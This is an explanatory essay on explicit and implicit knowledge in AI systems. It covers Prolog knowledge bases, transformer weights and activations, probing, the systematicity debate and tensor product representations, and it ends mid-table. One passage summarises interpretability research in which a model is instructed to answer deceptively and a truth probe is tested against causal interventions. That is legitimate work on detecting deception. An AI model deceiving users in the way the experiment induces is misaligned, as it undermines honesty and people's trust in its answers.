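# Explicit and implicit knowledge in AI systems, and whether a neural network's weights can be read as a theory

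## How do a rule-based program and a neural network each hold a fact?

Knowledge in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is explicit when the system stores it as distinct items, such as sentences in a formal language, that the system can find and use. It is implicit when the system carries the information, or acts in line with it, without storing it as such an item. Philosophers disagree about where the boundary lies, but the standard examples are clear enough. A rule-based program works from statements that a programmer wrote and that anyone who knows the notation can read. A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, instead uses weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set by a training procedure.

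Researchers have argued since the 1980s over how much this difference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that classicists think a mind represents information in strings of symbols, much as people do on paper, while connectionists think it stores information non-symbolically, in the strengths of the connections between simple units. The argument was first about human minds. It now also concerns machines that answer questions on nearly any subject, which raise the further question of whether weights that yield correct answers about a subject amount to a theory of it.

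### A fact in a knowledge base

A knowledge base is a stored collection of statements in a formal language. A separate program, the inference program, reads the statements and combines them. Here is a knowledge base of three lines in Prolog, a programming language built on logic:

```
capital_of(paris, france).
capital_of(rome, italy).
lies_in(X, Y) :- capital_of(X, Y).
```

The first two lines are facts. The last is a rule, which means that X lies in Y if X is the capital of Y. The symbol ":-" means "if", and the capital letters are variables that can stand for anything.

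Suppose a user asks which country Paris lies in, which in Prolog is `lies_in(paris, Y)`. The inference program can answer by backward chaining, a procedure that Williams, in *Logical Inferences Through Backward Chaining*, sets out for students. The program looks for a stored fact that matches the question. If there is none, it looks for a rule whose conclusion matches, and takes up the rule's condition as its new question. For Paris the run goes like this:

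1. The program searches for a fact of the form `lies_in(paris, …)` and finds none.
2. It finds a rule whose conclusion, `lies_in(X, Y)`, matches the question if X is `paris`.
3. It replaces the question with the rule's condition, `capital_of(paris, Y)`.
4. It searches the facts again, finds `capital_of(paris, france)`, and returns `france`.

No line of the program states that Paris lies in France; the program derives it from other lines. *Knowledge Base 2*, a lesson from a Prolog course, calls such a derived statement "only implicitly present" (Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz, 2003), so even a rule-based program, the standard example of explicit knowledge, holds some of its knowledge implicitly.

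To remove the fact, one deletes the line `capital_of(paris, france)`. The program then fails on two questions, what the capital of France is and where Paris lies, while its answers about Rome stay as they were. Deleting the rule has a different and equally predictable effect: the program still gives both capitals but can no longer place either city in a country. What nobody can do is delete "Paris lies in France" alone, since it has no line. (It would have one if the inference program worked forwards, adding every conclusion to the knowledge base as soon as it could draw it. Williams considers this impractical for large databases. It also makes deletion messier, because the derived line outlives the fact behind it unless the program keeps a record of where each line came from.)

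### The same question in a language model

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that the network computes afresh for each input. Each connection has a weight, a number that stays fixed while the network is in use. One unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 give an influence of 0.02. The receiving unit adds up these influences and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that returns 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. All the units do much the same arithmetic, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) compares the weights to the program in a conventional computer.

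Training sets the network's weights. For a language model, training starts from random weights, runs the model on a passage of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and shifts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, without anyone entering a fact about Paris.

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in full. Given the prompt "Paris lies in the country of", the model's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a large table of weights. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector.

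A layer makes two additions to each token's vector. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions in the text. For the last token, "of", an attention head scores that token and every token before it, and turns the scores into shares that sum to 1. It then multiplies each token's vector by a matrix of weights and adds up the results in proportion to the shares. A head that gives "Paris" a large share brings information about Paris to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

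The other addition comes from the feed-forward block, which treats each position separately. It contains thousands of units, usually called neurons. Neuron *u* has an input vector *k* and an output vector *v*, both made of weights. It multiplies the current vector *x* by *k*, applies a simple function *g*, and adds the resulting multiple of *v* to the stream:

output = *g*(*x*·*k*₁) *v*₁ + *g*(*x*·*k*₂) *v*₂ + …

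Ferrando and colleagues report that this formula is often read as a memory, in which each *k* detects a pattern in the text and each *v* is what the memory returns. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether single facts are stored in single neurons.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "of" by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the only candidates were "France", with a score of 5, and "Italy", with a score of 2, "France" would get a probability of about 95 per cent. The model then draws its next token from these probabilities.

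Both machines answer "France". The Prolog program reaches the answer through the fact about capitals, and its four steps also explain the answer. No statement about capitals appears at any stage in the transformer, and we cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model used anything like the rule, because "Paris" and "France" occur together so often in ordinary text that it could have learned the pairing directly.

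The matrices, the token table and the vectors *k* and *v* are weights, the same for every prompt. The vectors that flow through the layers are activations. So are the shares that attention computes, although the literature calls them "attention weights". Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can use because of its weights rather than its input. Suppose a prompt says that in a certain novel the French government moves to Lyon, and then asks for the capital of France in the novel. The model can answer "Lyon" because attention carries the word forward from the earlier sentence. No weight has changed, and in a new conversation the information is gone. A user can see, edit and delete a sentence in a prompt, much as they could a line in a knowledge base. The model's ability to make sense of the sentence, however, is parametric.

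### Many items in the same numbers

An engineer could give each item its own unit, such as one for Paris and another for Rome. The standard example is the "grandmother neuron", which fires only when a person thinks of their grandmother. Training tends to produce distributed representation instead, in which each item is represented across many units or weights, and each unit or weight helps represent many items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to pronounce English text. NETtalk represented vowels and consonants as two characteristic patterns of activity across all its hidden units (the units between input and output), rather than with a separate unit for each.

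Two units are enough to hold three cities in this way:

| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Rome | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Madrid | 0.26 | −0.97 |

A later part of the network identifies the active city by multiplying the two activations by the corresponding numbers in each city's pattern and adding up the products. The active city scores about 1 and the others about −0.5. Neither unit stands for any one city. Switching off unit 1 leaves Paris and Madrid correctly identified, but Rome's pattern then scores highest for Paris. Using only two units for three cities also means that when all three are active at once, their patterns cancel to zero, the same as when no city is active.

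Facts share weights in the same way. Suppose a layer turns each city's two-unit pattern into a two-unit pattern for its country. The layer has four weights for three facts. Each weight multiplies a number that is non-zero for every city, so changing any one weight alters the output for Paris, Rome and Madrid, and the layer has no equivalent of deleting one fact's line from the rule-based program.

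Researchers disagree about how closely large language models resemble the toy. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron with one function can still contribute to many facts. In one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, a neuron makes the model more likely to output "John" in two unrelated settings: when the prompt is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, and when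 it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grow, yet the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Neurons may well be easier to interpret than researchers once feared, but a fact still seems to depend on many of them.

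### Probes and causal interventions

Researchers can't read facts directly from a network's weights, so they test for information indirectly. One tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the network's activations. To look for "is a capital city", a researcher would run the network on many sentences about cities, record the vector at some layer each time, label each vector by whether the city is a capital, and fit a simple classifier to the labelled vectors. If the classifier does well on new cities, the activations contain enough information to tell capitals from other cities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many kinds of information present in activations.

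A probe may achieve high accuracy by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may instead be tracking which word it is given. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that, in the limit, such a probe measures only the statistical information that activations carry about a concept, whether or not the network uses it.

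A network can also hold the right answer without outputting it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a model's final layer to predict the correct candidate, using only trials on which the model had chosen the wrong one. In one condition the probe succeeded 74 per cent of the time, 37 times chance.

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to make a causal intervention, which means changing part of the internal state and checking whether the behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, they could run the model on "Paris lies in the country of", replace the vector at "Paris" in some middle layer with the vector at "Rome" from the same sentence about Rome, and see whether the answer changes to "Italy". If it does, the replaced vector helped determine the answer.

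Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two methods directly. They instructed the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that predicts truth from the model's activations. With a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned "features", they ranked the features by how strongly the probe relies on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top-16 lists had only two features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. In this one model and task, the features that only the probe relied on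 had a small effect, but most of what the probe used did not drive the answers.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects, where swapping some middle-layer vectors changes the model's answer even though a probe recovers little about the count from them. Such a swap shows that a vector affects the answer, but not that it carries the count.

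### The classical ideal

The three-line knowledge base needs no probe. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith stated the assumption behind systems of its kind in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (1982). His knowledge representation hypothesis, as quoted in Rapaport (2004), *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, is that "any mechanically embodied intelligent process" will contain structures that meet two conditions. First, outside observers naturally take the structures to represent, as propositions, the knowledge that the process exhibits. Second, however observers interpret them, the structures "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that manifests this knowledge.

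The inference program is formal in the sense that it responds to the shape of `capital_of(paris, france)` and would derive `lies_in(blip, blop)` from `capital_of(blip, blop)` by the same steps. Observers supply the meaning. The system behaves as if it understood its sentences because its designer chose rules for manipulating the shapes that respect what the sentences mean.

Not every conventional program meets the conditions. Brachman and Levesque's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2005) shows this with two short Prolog programs that print the colours of things. In the first, each colour is part of an instruction to print a phrase, such as "It's white" for snow. The second has a general instruction that consults a separate list of facts and rules, including that grass is made of vegetation and that vegetation is green. An observer could describe either program as knowing that snow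 is white. But only the second has a knowledge base, and only there could a programmer reuse the same lines for a new purpose, such as listing everything white. Brachman and Levesque concede that a program almost always performs better when its knowledge is built into specialised procedures.

Smith's hypothesis is modest as a recipe for building systems but very strong as a claim about every intelligent process. Transformers are a difficult case for the stronger claim, because nothing in a table of weights looks like a proposition to an observer. Such structures might still exist without being visible in the weights. Researchers can use a probe to propose a reading of the activations, then intervene on the network to test whether what the probe reads affects the output.

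In a knowledge base, a reader can point to each item, treat the statements and everything that follows from them as a theory, and check that theory line by line. For a trained network, three questions are open: whether it holds its knowledge in separate items, so that someone could find the fact about Paris and remove only that; whether its knowledge forms a theory of its subject; and whether anyone can check that knowledge without lines to read.

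## What makes a piece of knowledge explicit?

The Prolog program holds "Paris lies in France" implicitly because it has to derive that statement from other lines. People also call a neural network's knowledge implicit, but they don't mean that the network derives it from stored sentences. "Implicit" has at least four senses: it can describe knowledge that follows logically from stored statements, that shows only in behaviour, that takes work to get at, or that the system cannot state. The same piece of knowledge can be explicit in one sense and implicit in another.

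Suppose three programs can each produce the number 91 on request. The first stores it as a numeral, `91`. The second stores its prime factors, `7 × 13`. The third stores neither, but has a routine that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 13.

### What follows from the stored sentences

In the standard formal model of belief, due to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, an agent believes whatever is true in every possible world compatible with its beliefs. A logical consequence of a belief is true wherever the belief is, so the agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs. This result is awkward because it implies that anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem.

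Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, avoided this by separating two kinds of belief. An agent's explicit beliefs are those it actively holds, and its implicit beliefs are everything that follows from them. To keep the two apart, Levesque replaced possible worlds with "situations", in which a sentence can be true, false, neither or both. Suppose an agent explicitly believes *p* and also "if *p* then *q*", which logicians read as "not-*p* or *q*". In an ordinary world, both can be true only if *q* is true. But in a situation where *p* is both true and false, both beliefs are true even if *q* is not. The agent can therefore believe the premises explicitly and the conclusion only implicitly.

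Explicit beliefs in this logic are close to stored sentences, but Levesque also rejected accounts that treat belief as a list of strings, on which "*p* and *q*" and "*q* and *p*" would be different beliefs. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) extended his logic to several agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs. It also offered a second logic, in which an agent must be aware of a concept to have beliefs about it. An agent unaware of the concept of a prime number would not explicitly believe that 91 isn't prime, even though this follows from what it does believe.

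Given the axioms of arithmetic, the numeral 91 and its factors are each implicit in the other. The first two programs therefore contain the same facts and differ only in which ones are explicit. The routine can't be classified this way, because it is a series of instructions, and nothing follows from an instruction until someone describes in sentences what it does.

The logical sense also puts no limit on the work needed to derive a consequence. For numbers several hundred digits long, a computer can multiply two primes in a moment, but recovering them from the product can be so slow that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty. The factors are still implicit in the numeral, whether or not a system ever derives them.

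### What a program does without a line for it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program did not explicitly represent "I should get my queen out early" at any level. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) explains how a system can contain such information without representing it explicitly.

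Cummins first set aside the program's text, because whether a goal is explicit depends on what the system constructs as it runs. A program with a general rule for bringing out its highest-rated piece might build the goal "deploy the queen" in most openings. That goal would be explicit, even though no line of code mentions the queen. He assumed that Dennett's program never builds such a goal, and described three ways the program could still contain the information.

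Implicit knowledge might lie in the order of a program's steps. If a fault-finding program checks capacitors only after verifying the power supply, then whenever it reaches the capacitors it has the information that the power supply is working, without needing to store that fact. A chess program could similarly acquire a habit of bringing its queen out early if it considered its pieces from the lowest-rated upwards and accepted only aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so it would often reach the queen.

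The information might instead lie partly in the surroundings. Directions that consist only of left turns, right turns and counts of houses need the layout of the streets to pick out a particular address. Someone with such directions to two friends' homes would have to follow both sets, on the ground or on a map, to find out whether the friends live at the same place. In the chess case, good opponents might regularly reply in ways that force the queen out to protect the knights. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out early would then be the opponent's goal.

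Or the programmer might have written the instruction outright: if it is early in the game, deploy the queen. Even then, Cummins denied that the program believes it should do so. It executes the rule much as a rubber band "executes" the rule of stretching when pulled. For a representation to count as knowledge or belief, he argued, the system must be able to use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. The program's record of the current position can play that role, but the instruction cannot. (This is a looser notion than the tacit knowledge of the philosopher Martin Davies, which requires a causal structure inside the system corresponding to the unwritten rule.)

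The routine for 91 is inexplicit in Cummins's sense until it runs and returns the total. After that, the system has an explicit 91. If the routine instead printed one dot in the first row, two in the second, and so on up to 13, tracking only the current row and the place within it, it would reliably print 91 dots without ever holding the number 91 in memory. A program that printed one dot for each name on a list of 91 guests would contain even less information about the number, because the length of the list would determine how many dots it printed.

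### How quickly the system can get at it

The obvious model for explicitness is a word on a page. It has a definite place and a single definite meaning, keeps that meaning when moved, and is immediately available to anyone who knows the language. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) argued that our intuitions about these properties conflict. Something can be in plain view and still take work to use. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence meaning that officers whom other officers police also police officers, but few readers see this immediately. Likewise, `7 × 13` is plainly there in the second program's memory, but a process that needs the number must still multiply.

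Kirsh gave priority to how information is used, writing that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed" (quoted in Steiner, 2005, *Mental Explicitness*). Kirsh's test was whether an item can be read in constant time, meaning that the number of steps stays under a fixed limit regardless of the item's size. By this test, an item explicitly encodes whatever the system's processes can get from it within that limit.

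On this test, a format makes some facts about a number explicit but not others. The last digit is explicit in the numeral, because a program can read it off in one step however long the numeral is. The smallest prime factor is explicit in an ordered list of the number's prime factors. The last digit isn't explicit in that list or in the routine, because finding it takes more multiplications as the list gets longer and more additions as the routine counts further.

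In 1995 the computer scientist Robert Hadley replied that Kirsh had not shown ordinary usage to be seriously confused. He also objected that requiring constant time is far too strict, because longer sentences take longer to parse, so virtually every sentence of natural language would be ruled out. Numerals have the same problem, since a program needs two steps to read the digits of 91 and a hundred to read those of a hundred-digit number. Hadley proposed definitions that preserve the straightforward cases, and maintained that classicists and connectionists had been arguing about something real.

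Hadley's objection seems right against a sharp cut-off, but information can still be more or less explicit depending on how few steps a system needs to use it. The philosopher Andy Clark treated explicitness as a matter of degree in this way, and also considered how many different uses the system can make of the information. A number that only one subroutine can read would score high on ease of use and low on variety.

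Steiner thought that this approach confuses being accessible with being accessed. A sleeping person's knowledge of French is accessible, but Steiner held that explicitness concerns what is present in the system at a given time. Steiner also pointed out that the early stages of vision may contain distinct representations that the rest of the mind can't access. Under a test based on availability to the whole system, these would not count as explicit, even though they are physically present and have effects.

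### What the system can state

In psychology, "explicit" often means that a person can put the knowledge into words. English speakers say "big red bus" and not "red big bus", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives.

Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed in 1993 that knowledge often begins in a procedure and only later becomes available to the rest of the mind. *Cognizers’ Innards and Connectionist Nets* (Abrahamsen, 1993) describes three stages in which a child first builds a working procedure, such as one for drawing a person, then recodes it so that other processes can handle its parts, and finally recodes it in a form open to consciousness and speech. In several areas that Karmiloff-Smith studied, children reached these stages at about three to four, five, and six to seven years of age. When an experimenter asks for a drawing of a man who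 does not exist, a child who has begun this recoding may follow the usual drawing routine but leave out a leg. At a later stage, the child can swap an arm and a leg.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, quoted by Dennett (1993) in *Learning and Labeling*, describe knowledge that has not yet been recoded as "in the system" but not yet "to the system". They thought that simple neural networks were good models of this first stage, because a network does not keep what it knows separate from the process of using it. One way they suggested to move beyond this stage was to copy a trained network and prune the least relevant units from the copy. Other processes could handle the pruned copy more easily, while the original would keep its skill.

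The dot-printing routine is at the first stage. It reaches the next stage when another process can alter its parts, for example by leaving out the fifth row, which gives 86 dots. It reaches the last stage when the system can answer "91" if asked how many dots the full triangle has.

Critics doubted that the child's new abilities require new representations. Abrahamsen described how a child might manage the odd drawings by learning to coordinate two old resources, the drawing procedure and the concepts of body parts. Carassa and Tirassa argued that the model describes how a system uses knowledge, not how it represents it. Dennett accepted redescription but suspected that it depends on language. On his account, a toddler who repeats "Hot!" near the stove, with little idea of what it means, acquires a label that can later become an object of thought. A polar bear copes expertly with snow but,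 without such labels, cannot consider snow in general. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought it more likely that language is a product of the ability to redescribe. If Abrahamsen is right, a system can become able to report what it knows without changing how it stores that knowledge, so its reports are weak evidence about storage.

### Explicit to whom?

Three of the four senses depend on what reads the stored item. For example, the numeral for 91 in base 13 is `70`, meaning seven thirteens and no ones. A program that works in base 13 can detect from the final zero that the number is divisible by 13, but one that works in base 10 interprets the same two digits as seventy.

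A compressed file is a more extreme case. Someone who opens a ZIP file in a text editor sees gibberish, and if the compression is good, the bits look nearly random even to a statistician. But the decoder uses every bit. Some groups of bits stand for characters, and others are instructions to copy text that has already appeared. The file is explicit to its decoder, which has to run before the text is explicit to us.

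Cummins made the same point about the chess program. Its code may be stored on a disk, but there it is data for the interpreter that runs the program, not for the program itself. The reader can also be a mind. tsvibt (2023) observes that a formula may be fully explicit for the person who worked it out and much less so for someone who receives it ready-made, who may be able to define every term and still not know what to do with the formula.

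Calling something explicit requires specifying a reader and limiting how much work it may do. Without that limit, any number's factors would be explicit in its numeral to a reader that knew how to factor. A probe powerful enough to compute a property for itself raises the same problem. Dennett's definition, as Steiner quotes it, includes the reader. It counts information as explicit if the functionally relevant place in the system contains a physically structured object, built from elements that have an interpretation, and the system has a mechanism for reading that object. This kind of definition is the most useful for machines because researchers can look for the object with probes and test with interventions whether the system uses it.

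### Weights, activations and written reasoning

Suppose a user asks a language model for 7 × 13 + 9. The model writes "7 × 13 = 91", and then "so the answer is 100".

A neural network's weights contain no sentences, so in the logical sense they hold nothing explicit and nothing from which consequences could follow. In Cummins's terms, they look like a program that the network executes. The software that runs the network reads the file of weights, but the network cannot use one of its own weights as a premise. If explicitness is defined by speed of access, however, much of the same knowledge counts as explicit. A 60-layer transformer uses all 60 layers for every token, so producing any fact that it can give as its next word takes the same number of layers. Steiner noted in 2005 that knowledge stored in connection weights is explicit for those who define explicitness by access, but not for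 classicists.

Activations qualify as explicit more easily under Steiner's own definition. A system represents something explicitly at a given moment if a distinct physical structure is present whose function is to carry that content. The structure may share parts with others, as long as it doesn't coincide with another entirely. In the toy network that held three cities in two units, the pattern (0.71, 0.71) explicitly represents Paris while it is active, even though both units also serve Rome and Madrid. The four weights that turned cities into countries contain no distinct structure for any of the three facts, so they represent none of them explicitly.

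Probes and interventions can test whether a real model has a distinct pattern for 91 at some layer, but what they find may be hard to interpret. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) gives the example of a counter in a loop, which makes sense only to someone who understands the program it belongs to. The row number in the dot-printing routine is such a counter, and a probe could track it perfectly from 1 to 13 without revealing what it is for.

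The written line "7 × 13 = 91" is explicit in all four senses. It is a sentence with logical consequences, the model produced it while running, attention gives the model quick access to it, and a user can read it. But the model may not have used the line to reach its final answer. A researcher could test this by changing 91 to 81 and checking whether the final answer changes to 90. The line also doesn't show whether the model calculated the product or recalled it, so the method can remain implicit even when the result is explicit.

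| Sense | Knowledge is explicit when | Weights | Activations | Written reasoning | What an inspector has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | the system holds it as a statement, and not just statements that entail it | No statements to assess | None, unless a tested reading supplies them | Explicit | Read the statements and work out what follows |
| Behavioural | the running system builds an item with that content | Inexplicit | Explicit if a distinct pattern carries it | Explicit | Observe many cases, then look inside for the cause |
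| Procedural | the system can use it in few steps | Explicit for facts the model can produce at once | Explicit to later layers that can use them | Explicit to the model | Name the reader and measure how much work it does |
| Reportable | the system can state it | The model can state many facts but not the weights behind them | Explicit only where the model can describe them | Explicit | Ask the system, then check its answer against what it does |

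## Do neural networks replace symbols or build them?

A pattern of activations can represent Paris explicitly even when the same units also help represent Rome and Madrid. Representing a fact also requires representing how things are related, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but mean different things. A Prolog program distinguishes them by position, as `chase(cats, dogs)` and `chase(dogs, cats)`, but a vector of activations has no obvious equivalent of these positions. Since the 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have disagreed over whether networks can do without symbols or must build them in some other form. Experiments from 2026 suggest that trained networks do build something close to symbolic structure, at least for simple, regular tasks.

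### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 two defenders of the classical view, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that neural networks could not explain a basic fact about thought. They agreed with connectionists that a mind has internal states that represent the world. The disagreement was about whether those states have parts. On the classical view, a complex representation consists of simpler ones, and its meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn took connectionists to reject this. Their argument runs as follows:

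1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Classical symbols explain why. The two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind that can build one can build the other.
3. If each thought were a single item without parts, having one would no more guarantee having the other than understanding "rabbit" guarantees understanding "tree".
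4. A network without structured representations therefore leaves systematicity unexplained.
5. A network could have structured representations, but it would then merely implement a classical system, as a chip implements a program, and the classical theory would still be the right account of thinking.

To support the claim that thought is systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared speaking a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps with sentences, although they do with vocabulary, since a person can know the word "cat" and not "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals were systematic too. They thought it would be odd to find a creature that could learn to pick the picture with the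 square larger than the triangle but never the one with the triangle larger than the square. They granted that this was an empirical question and said they were prepared to bet on the answer.

They also anticipated that a network might have one feature for John as the lover and another for the girl as the beloved, with no internal structure in either. Such a network could easily have one of the two thoughts without the other, because an atomic feature "John-agent" is no more closely related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle".

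In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that connectionists had never given up structured representation, and pointed to numerous attempts to build it into networks. If they are right, step 4 applies only to some networks and the argument depends mainly on step 5. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) described the challenge as explaining systematicity without merely implementing a classical architecture. Several models had appeared by then, but it was generally unclear whether any had met the challenge, which depends heavily on the word "merely". The philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton, commenting on Smolensky's 1988 article, saw nothing "mere" in discovering that a symbol processor emerges from a network, since that would explain how the processor works.

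### Rules that hold approximately

Smolensky thought that symbolic theories describe something real in a network, but only approximately. In what he called the subsymbolic paradigm, a concept is a pattern across many units, and each unit stands for a feature finer than any concept we have a word for. Each connection acts as a soft constraint, which other connections can outweigh, and the network settles into a state that satisfies the constraints as well as it can. The result can look like rule-following from the outside, even though the network doesn't look up rules and apply them.

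According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1986 neural network learned the past tense of 460 English verbs, regular and irregular, in about 200 training rounds. During training it produced "broked" for "break", much as children do, although nobody had given it a rule about adding "-ed". Critics pointed out that it did badly on some new regular verbs, which someone who knew the rule would get right.

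Smolensky used an analogy from physics to explain the difference between approximating symbols and implementing them. When a computer runs a Lisp program, its machine code implements the program, and the Lisp description is exactly true of what the machine does. Quantum mechanics does not implement Newtonian mechanics in this sense. Newton's laws are strictly false, but quantum mechanics explains when they nearly hold, and for most everyday events they give the only explanation anyone can work out. Smolensky expected symbolic rules to have the same standing as Newton's laws.

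Eliminativists hold that symbolic theories are folklore and have no place in a science of how networks or minds work. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can think systematically only by implementing a symbol system, in which case the symbolic description is exact. Smolensky holds a third position, limitivism, which says that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, for example as the number of units grows or as stored patterns overlap less, but never quite become them.

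Limitivism and eliminativism are less distinct than they seem. Stephen Stich, who later argued alongside William Ramsey and Joseph Garon that some networks contain no separate beliefs, compared symbols to caloric, the fluid that physicists once took heat to be. The theory of moving molecules removed caloric from physics, but Smolensky answered that it also vindicated thermodynamics, the large-scale science of heat. Both can be right, because a theory's laws may still hold after scientists reject the objects it proposed. The question for trained networks is then how accurately symbolic laws describe them, which researchers can measure.

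### How to put a sentence into a vector

Suppose a network represents "cats" as (2, 1), "dogs" as (1, 3) and "chase" as (0, 2). The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors for its words. "Cats chase dogs" then becomes (3, 6), and so does "dogs chase cats", because addition ignores word order. The network needs some way to attach each element to its position, which is called the binding problem.

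Smolensky proposed tensor product representations as a solution. Each position, or role, gets a vector of its own, just as each element, or filler, does. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1), and leave out the verb for now, since it is the same in both sentences. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role and write the products in a grid, with a row for each filler number and a column for each role number:

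```
cats as subject:   2×1  2×0   =   2  0
                   1×1  1×0       1  0

dogs as object:    1×1  1×1   =   1  1
                   3×1  3×1       3  3
```

The sentence is the sum of the two grids. Reversing the sentence gives a different sum:

```
cats chase dogs:   3  1        dogs chase cats:   3  2
                   4  3                           4  1
```

The left-hand columns are the same, because both sentences contain the same nouns. The right-hand columns differ.

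Getting an element back out is called unbinding. To find the subject, we need a vector that gives 1 when multiplied by the subject role and 0 when multiplied by the object role. The vector (1, −1) does this, since 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Multiplying each row of the grid for "cats chase dogs" by this vector gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which is (2, 1), or "cats". The vector for finding the object is (0, 1), and it gives (1, 3), or "dogs".

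The verb needs a role too, and here two dimensions run out. If its role were (0, 1), the subject would come back as "cats" minus "chase", or (2, −1). Exact unbinding requires role vectors that are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a combination of the others, and at most two vectors can be independent in two dimensions. A third number solves the problem. With subject (1, 0, 0), object (1, 1, 0) and verb (0, 0, 1), the full sentence is:

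```
3  1  0
4  3  2
```

The last column is "chase", and (1, −1, 0) still recovers "cats". Real networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where unbinding often works well even when the roles aren't strictly independent.

Tensor products offer an explanation of systematicity, because both sentences use the same vector for "cats" and a system that can bind it to one role can bind it to the other. They also show why the dispute over implementation is hard to settle. In the grid for "cats chase dogs", the 3 at the top left is the sum of 2 from "cats" and 1 from "dogs". The parts can be recovered, but no cell of the grid belongs to one word the way the characters `cats` do in a line of Prolog.

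### Looking for the structure in trained networks

Smolensky offered tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary networks arrive at them through training. (Smolensky is one of the authors.) Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps:

1. They run a trained network on many inputs and record the vectors with which it encodes them.
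2. They choose a hypothesis about the fillers and roles in each input.
3. They fit a tensor product model to the recorded vectors. Fitting adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, and a linear transformation that turns the grid into a vector of the right size.
4. They give the model new inputs, feed its vectors to the rest of the network in place of the network's own, and count how often the final output is still entirely correct.

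The whole encoding process then reduces to one equation:

encoding = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

Here each *f* is a filler, each *r* is a role, and ⊗ is the multiplication that produced the grids above. *W* stretches and rotates the result, and *b* shifts it. These adjustments are included because a trained network's numbers need not be arranged as they would be in a textbook. A height in feet is equivalent to the same height in metres, and *W* allows for the same kind of difference in many dimensions.

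McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. Interleaving means taking letters alternately from the two ends of the list. The fillers were the letters, and there were five rival schemes for the roles, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles in total |
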